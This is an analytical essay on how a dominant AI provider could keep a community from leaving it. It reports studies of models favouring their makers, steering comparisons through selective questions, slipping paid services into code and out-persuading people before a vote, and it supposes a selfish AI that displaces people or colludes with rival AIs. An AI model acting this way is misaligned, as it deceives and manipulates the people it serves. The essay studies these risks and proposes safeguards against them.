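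### If the AI can replace people or make deals with rivals

Thompson's results depend most on the AI needing what people produce. He defends this assumption with comparative advantage, since an AI might have more valuable things to do than make zinc. That is plausible while the AI's own capacity is scarce. But suppose machines could use the valley's land and earn the AI 70 a year after costs. If it drove the people out, it would then receive 70 a year instead of the small s that Thompson's condition assumed. With T at 40, the condition becomes 30δ ≥ 60, which no δ below 1 can satisfy. In general, the AI shows no restraint if people are worth less to it than whatever would replace them.

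An AI that wants nothing from people might ignore them but still pollute their air or cover their fields with solar panels. Thompson suggests that people could pay the AI to do less harm. This would be difficult if they owned nothing it wanted, and if they offered it their land, it might take the land without paying for it.

Rivals also protect people only if those rivals compete. Suppose two AIs each control an equal population and agree to take 60 a year instead of 40. If one goes back to 40, everyone moves to it and it collects 80 for a year, after which both take 40. At a δ of 0.67, keeping the agreement is worth 180 and breaking it is worth 160. So in this example, an AI patient enough to skim is also patient enough to collude. The two could also agree to return anyone who fled, as Russian landowners did once the law let them recover runaway serfs.

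The model is therefore a good answer to the claim that a powerful, selfish AI must take everything, but it gives less support to the idea of a parallel human economy. People in the model escape one AI by moving to another that is strong enough to protect them. If the valley's households moved somewhere no AI protected, the AI they left could follow them and take what they made there.

### Who would be able to do it

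A private company can refuse to sell to customers who leave, buy the land around them, cut off a service they rely on, or lobby for rules that only its own systems meet. It usually can't imprison them, and it needs a state to tax them or send police after them. A state already has those powers, and may not want to lose taxpayers or let a region do without a system it considers important to national security. An AI system acting for itself could work through a company or a state, or use force directly if it controlled enough machines.

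In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a worst case, not a forecast, in which the power of companies and governments merges. Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules on land, energy and data. They then help finance the companies, limit competition and guard their models against theft. With cheaper capital and lighter regulation, the companies buy energy suppliers, chip makers and other businesses, until they and the security services are hard to tell apart.

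Such a partnership could punish people without passing a law. It could deny them access to the leading models or give them worse ones, and Carvalho points out that they might struggle to prove it. A whole country could lose much of its labour if its offices and factories depended on foreign AI. The valley's households would face this danger while their clinics and accounts still ran on the provider's systems. Once they had replaced those systems, the partnership would need other means, such as withdrawing their doctors' licences or seizing their land for a power station.

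Carvalho acknowledges that cheap AI would weaken these threats, because people who run capable models themselves have less to fear from losing access. But a government might then restrict models it considered dangerous, which would restore the leading companies' power and could make it illegal for a valley to use its own server.

Carvalho's deeper worry applies even if many companies sell AI. Governments and wealthy people have historically needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which gave them a reason to pay for schools and hospitals and to give way when people protested. If AI and robots did the work, this reason would disappear. Surveillance could also make protest less effective. He cites research finding that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that these systems helped suppress it.

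### How courts, elections and other countries can keep exits open

Many people would reply that this underrates the institutions that already limit power. Carvalho acknowledges these institutions but thinks AI could break them. Courts can stop a government from binding people to an employer. In 1911, the United States Supreme Court struck down an Alabama law that in effect let employers have workers jailed for quitting while they owed money on an advance. The practice continued elsewhere, and the Court struck down a similar Florida law in 1944. Courts are slow and depend on officials to obey them, but they make a ban on leaving harder to maintain.

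Voters can remove a government that prevents them from leaving, which most Africans who paid hut taxes could not do. Elections protect small groups less reliably. A valley of 3,000 people might want to leave while most of the country likes the provider and wants everyone to pay for the systems it runs. The valley's residents would then need rights that a majority could not easily take away, or allies who expected to need the same rights later.

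Other countries can offer refuge or trade, so a government that mistreats people may lose them to its neighbours, as East Germany did when Hungary opened its border in 1989. This competition works best when the neighbours want more workers and taxpayers. If machines did most of the work, a country might see refugees as an expense and turn them away. Carvalho expects many countries to depend on American AI for their economies and defence. Such countries might hesitate to shelter people whom the United States or its leading companies wanted back.

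These limits are strongest now, while governments still need people's work and taxes, and while several companies and countries have advanced AI. Communities that want to keep the option of leaving could use this time to get specific rights into law, such as a cap on exit fees, a right to pay local taxes in local work, and a rule that no licence to practise medicine or teach may depend on using one provider's systems. A later government could repeal all of these, but it would have to do so openly, giving courts and voters a chance to object.

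## When the provider's systems shape the community's own decisions

A community may stay with a provider even when it is legally free to leave and would be better off elsewhere. To leave, its members must notice that their terms are bad, judge the alternatives and agree on a plan, and someone must have the authority to carry it out. If they rely on the provider's AI for this work, the provider can influence every step.

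Suppose the town hall for the valley's 3,000 people buys all its AI from the dominant provider. One system drafts the budget, another handles purchasing and a third answers residents' questions. The provider then raises its yearly fee from $600,000 to $900,000. Running an open-weight model would cost about $720,000 by the earlier estimate, so leaving would save the town about $180,000 a year.

In an invented example, if the town has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of the four steps, and success at one step doesn't affect the others, it has about a 66 per cent chance of leaving. If the provider's influence lowers the chance at each step to 70 per cent, the town's chance of leaving falls to about 24 per cent. The provider can therefore make leaving unlikely without controlling any single decision. Researchers have measured several kinds of influence separately, but none of the studies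 described here measures whether a community leaves a provider.

### Noticing that the terms are bad

The treasurer asks the budgeting assistant why AI spending is 50% higher than last year. The assistant replies that residents are using it more, which may be true but leaves out the price rise. If every neighbouring town buys from the same provider, the treasurer has no other price to compare.

Some AI models favour the companies that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts, and scored how favourable the answers were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI gave more favourable answers about their own company than about the others. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba.

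On their scale, 0 means that a model treats its maker like any other company, and 1 means that it always defends its maker and always condemns the rest. xAI's models scored 0.15, which is larger than it looks because no usable model could come near 1. In one answer about a customer who had waited over a month for help with a billing problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 advised keeping the subscription. Finke and Casper chose this answer because it was unusually favourable, but a treasurer who received it might well find it sensible. Someone could see the bias only by comparing many answers about different companies.

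Other tests give mixed results. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post about AGI and estimated the chance that language models would lead to it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same estimate whether or not the post was tagged with OpenAI's name, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly lower one when the tag was Google's. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found large biases that followed whatever identity the experimenters gave a model. Models told that they were "Kingo", a fictitious model, preferred the fictitious company that had supposedly trained them. Telling a model who made it may therefore be enough to make it loyal, without any training for loyalty. The town can't assume that its assistant is biased, but a few conversations aren't enough to rule it out.

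### Judging the alternatives

When the treasurer suspects that the fee is too high, she asks the purchasing assistant to compare suppliers. The assistant can steer her without saying anything false, by choosing which questions to ask. Suppose the provider's system scores 9 for speed and 2 for how easily the town could move its records elsewhere, while a rival scores 6 and 9. The town cares twice as much about moving its records as about speed, so the rival should win by 24 to 13. But if the assistant asks only how fast the clinic needs its answers, it compares the systems only on speed, and the provider wins by 9 to 6.

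*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this kind of steering with simulated shoppers, so it doesn't show how much real buyers would lose. It found that a more elaborate protection added little to asking neutral questions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested whether twelve models would push sponsored products, and again a simple protection worked. A user instruction of about thirty tokens removed the effect in every model, although it did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. The treasurer could use such an instruction at no cost, but she would first have to suspect a bias.

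An assistant can also change the town's options while doing an unrelated task. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) began when one of its researchers asked a Google model to fix a bug and got back code that used Google's paid speech-recognition service. If the provider's AI repairs the town's bookkeeping program this way a few times a year, the program may end up depending on a dozen of the provider's services. The town would then find it harder to leave the provider, although nobody had decided to buy those services.

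People also need enough skill to notice a poor comparison, and they may lose it if AI does their work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without AI. The doctors may have lost some skill, but the mix of patients could also have changed, since the study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods.

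A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
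| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after they used AI. The result can't exclude a moderate loss, partly because three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The two studies don't settle whether a few months of AI help does lasting harm.

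The doctors in both studies still did most of the work themselves, whereas a treasurer who only approves finished budgets gets much less practice. A 2014 study of airline pilots suggests which of her skills might decline first. Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well but had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising failed instruments. The treasurer may likewise stop noticing when a figure looks wrong long before she forgets how to fill in a budget.

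### Agreeing on a plan

The treasurer proposes leaving the provider, and residents ask the town's information service, which runs on the provider's systems, what that would mean for them. The service can warn parents about risks to the school's lessons, patients about risks to their records, and shopkeepers about late payments. Each risk may be real, but no resident hears how small the other risks are or how much the town would save. If a separate economy needs three-quarters of the households to join, the provider only has to discourage slightly more than a quarter of them.

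AI is already better at this kind of persuasion than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

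| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the experimenters made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Persuasion depended more on how many claims an AI or a person made than on how many were accurate, and people largely could not tell which were false.

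The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Such a difference could change the result of a close vote. Suppose 1,100 of the town's 2,000 voters want to leave and 900 want to stay. In the experiments, 48 per cent of people who opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 34 per cent of those who talked to the most successful group of human persuaders. If 250 of the voters who want to leave talked to a canvasser as successful as that group, 85 would change their minds and the town would still vote to leave, by 1,015 to 985. If they talked to the AI, 120 would change their minds and the town would vote to stay,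 by 1,020 to 980.

However, the AI's effect on people's opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. The provider would therefore gain most from conversations just before a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested paid volunteers talking to strangers, and neighbours may be more persuasive than strangers. Most residents wouldn't spend 14 minutes discussing a contract with an AI unless they already used it every day, as they do in this town.

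The provider could influence the vote even if it stayed out of the campaign. If the groups for and against leaving both write their leaflets with its AI, the provider can decide which arguments the AI will make well. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain power in this way even when everybody has equal access to it.

### Who has the authority to act

Suppose the town votes to leave anyway. Its contract renews automatically unless someone cancels 90 days ahead, the purchasing system approves its own payments, and only the provider's software contains the schedule for the water pumps. The clerk who used to handle contracts has retired, so although the council has the legal authority to leave, nobody there knows how to do it.

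The town may have given up this control for good reasons. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the knowledge needed is scattered among people who often can't put it into words. By his argument, the town's road foreman should decide when to send out the plough, because he knows which bend freezes first. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this case for local decisions, because it can turn the foreman's knowledge into data that a central office can use and lets that office handle far more data at once.

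In their model, two local managers, each running a café for example, work with a headquarters. Each party puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and then they bargain over the proceeds. A manager who owns her café could run it alone if bargaining failed, so what she learns raises her fallback income. If headquarters owns the café, her fallback income is zero, so she has less reason to learn.

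Let 1 be the extra output from a little more effort when the manager works with headquarters and they have only her café. Coordinating both cafés changes this to λ, and working alone in her own café changes it to α. The bargaining rule gives a weight of 1/6 to what she could produce with headquarters and 1/2 to what she could produce alone. The remaining 1/3 goes to what all three produce together, which is the same whoever owns the cafés. The part of her reward that depends on ownership is therefore

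if headquarters owns both cafés: λ ÷ 6

if she owns her café: 1 ÷ 6 + α ÷ 2

The first amount is larger when

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also tries harder when it owns the cafés, so under this condition central ownership produces more in total. It is enough for coordination to multiply the value of her effort by more than 2.5 if α is 0.5, or by more than 1.3 if α is 0.1.

Hayek's argument corresponds to the case where headquarters can't run a café without the manager's knowledge. Owning the second café then adds nothing while its manager is away, so there is no gain from coordination and the managers should own their cafés. Once AI has captured what the managers know, the condition applies again.

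With N cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N ÷ K) × [1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)]

For ten cafés and an α of 0.5, λ would have to exceed about 8.1 if headquarters could follow two of them, but only 1.6 if it could follow all ten. Better AI raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can follow, which makes central control easier to justify.

The provider's system might learn in a few winters what the town's foreman knows, and then schedule ploughs for fifty towns at once. Every town could get clearer roads for less money. But a larger total benefit doesn't guarantee the town a larger share of it. Once the system schedules the ploughs, the next foreman has less reason to learn the roads, so the town is less able to manage without the provider, which can then raise its fee.

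Some companies centralised decisions this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest retailers' share of American sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. This fits their argument, but a few companies can dominate a market and still leave many decisions to their shops.

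### Whether AI could move decisions the other way

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a response to their paper, Goldfarb points out that headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to put into words. A café owner with AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might then leave the chain. Goldfarb expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did, and notes that online platforms already give small sellers tools that only large companies used to have.

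Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could move outwards from headquarters, but think central control would still be better where coordination matters greatly. They also expect people to keep some decisions, because AI handles rare situations badly or because the law requires a human doctor or judge. They expect such cases to make up a smaller part of the economy as AI improves.

Goldfarb's argument is convincing for a town that can run its own AI and keep its own records. But he acknowledges that the outcome depends on competition between several AI models, and a dominant provider would face little competition. Both sides can be right. For example, a shopkeeper on an online platform chooses what to sell but could lose her customers if the platform closed her account.

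### When institutions need people less

The council may become less interested in what residents want. Kulveit and colleagues, like Carvalho, worry that governments will neglect people whose work and taxes they no longer need. They compare an AI economy with *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. These governments can often pay for loyalty without asking citizens for much, so they have less reason to give them a say.

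Suppose the town collects $10 million a year, $8 million from residents and $2 million from the provider's data centre. The council has to avoid angering the residents. If AI takes over most of their work, the amounts might reverse. A council that helped residents leave the provider's market could then lose $8 million a year if the provider closed the data centre in response.

Kulveit and colleagues add that governments have always needed people to carry out their orders. A police officer can refuse to evict a family, and a clerk can interpret a rule generously, but an automated office might do neither. AI could also write laws so complicated that residents need AI to understand them. The town might still hold elections while its councillors relied on the provider's systems to find out what the law allowed.

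Their argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas used to spread only through people. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. AI can now write stories, recommend them and discuss them with millions of people, so an idea could spread even if it did those people no good, and before they had learned to resist it. In the valley, the habit of repairing things together makes leaving easier. That habit might fade simply because residents spent their evenings with AI companions, which don't need help with repairs.

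Kulveit and colleagues see problems with relying on one institution to correct another. If the government taxes AI companies and shares the money, for example, people become dependent on the government just when it needs them less. Companies can also use their wealth to influence the government that is supposed to restrain them.

The comparison with oil states is weaker than it looks. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011, using long historical records, that dependence on oil and minerals did not promote dictatorship. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil did begin to hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took the profits that foreign companies had kept. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work but vote. Depending on citizens therefore gives governments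 one reason to respond to them, but well-established rights can partly replace that dependence.

There is less evidence for the cultural argument. Kulveit and colleagues mention "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote about it so widely that it entered the training data of later models, some of which can easily imitate it. This shows that a pattern can spread partly through AI, but Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this one did little harm.

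### AI agents that help people leave

AI could also make every step easier. An AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself, could read the town's contract, warn the treasurer before the cancellation date and ask ten suppliers for prices overnight. If comparing suppliers used to take 200 hours of staff time, the town might have done it once every five years, but with an agent it could do it every month.

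In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect such agents to make searching easier and so increase competition between sellers. Agents could also bargain for people. A negotiator does better if she is less desperate for a deal than the person she represents, and the town could instruct an agent to reject any fee above $720,000. An agent could also collect every household's conditions for leaving and look for a plan that satisfied most of them, which would take volunteers months.

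This works less well if the provider's agent is much better. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which some AI agents got much better deals than others. They also describe pricing programs that learned to keep prices high without their owners agreeing to it, so agents from several sellers might not compete as hard as the town hopes.

Mistakes matter more when everyone relies on the same agent. If a thousand households each used a different agent, some agents might underrate a rival supplier and others might overrate it, so the errors would roughly cancel. If all the households used the provider's agent, they would share its errors, and a rival it underrated could lose most of its customers even if its product were no worse.

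*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant comparing several brands has no reason to favour one merchant's revenue. This is plausible when the town buys snowploughs, but it doesn't hold when the town asks the provider's agent whether to replace the provider. The provider might still keep its agent honest, because customers who discovered a bias could leave for a rival, but this restraint is weak when the provider has few rivals.

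*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies the legal duties of trustees and others who act on someone else's behalf to AI developers. A developer that profits from keeping users engaged and controls the features that engage them has a conflict of interest, even if nobody has been harmed. Correcting the AI's answers doesn't end the conflict, because the developer still has the same interest when it makes its next decision. By this reasoning, the town needs another adviser when it considers leaving, however good the provider's advice has been so far.

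### Safeguards for each step

The town needs *independent advice* to notice bad terms. The treasurer could put the same questions to a rival's model and an open-weight one, and once a year pay an accountant who doesn't use the provider's AI. She could also test the provider's assistant by asking it about the same 50 per cent price rise twice, attributed first to the provider and then to a rival. Answers vary, so she would need many such pairs, and several towns could share the work. Within this safeguard, neutral questions and comparison tables have the most direct evidence.

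The town needs *retained skills* to judge alternatives. One employee could draft part of the budget without AI each year and compare it with the assistant's version. The Norwegian doctors kept their skills while they continued to perform colonoscopies themselves. The pilots' difficulties suggest that the employee should practise finding errors and setting priorities, which are harder to maintain than routine calculation.

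To judge alternatives, the town also needs *records that can be moved*. Besides its accounts, it should keep its own current copies of its contracts and pump schedules. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention laws on moving data as a force against centralisation but do not test them. In the telephone market, the economist Brian Viard found that phone companies lowered their prices after 1993, when American businesses became able to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed company. A town's records are harder to move than a phone number, so the effect may be smaller.

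Residents trying to agree on a plan need the same independent advice, and time to use it. The town could require its information service to give short answers and link to arguments from both sides. In the experiments, slowing the AI and shortening its messages reduced its influence, although it still persuaded people about as well as the coached debaters did. The town could also hold a second vote six months after the first. Because the AI's influence faded over that time, the second vote would better reflect what residents wanted, unless the provider repeated its campaign.

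The community can act on the plan only if humans have authority over its contracts. The council could ban automatic renewal and require two named people to approve every extension. The same people should hold the administrator passwords, and a deputy should know how to use them. They also need the independent adviser's report before they sign, so that they don't just approve whatever the provider's assistant recommends.

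*Rehearsed switching* tests all of this at once. For one day every three months, the town could pay bills, answer residents and run the pumps without the provider, using routing software to send its requests to another model. If 20 employees took part at $300 per person per day, the rehearsals would cost $24,000 a year, well below the $180,000 the town could save by leaving. The first rehearsal would probably go badly. It might reveal that the clinic's appointments depended on a program nobody had listed, and the town could fix that while the provider was still willing to help. A successful rehearsal would also improve the town's bargaining position.
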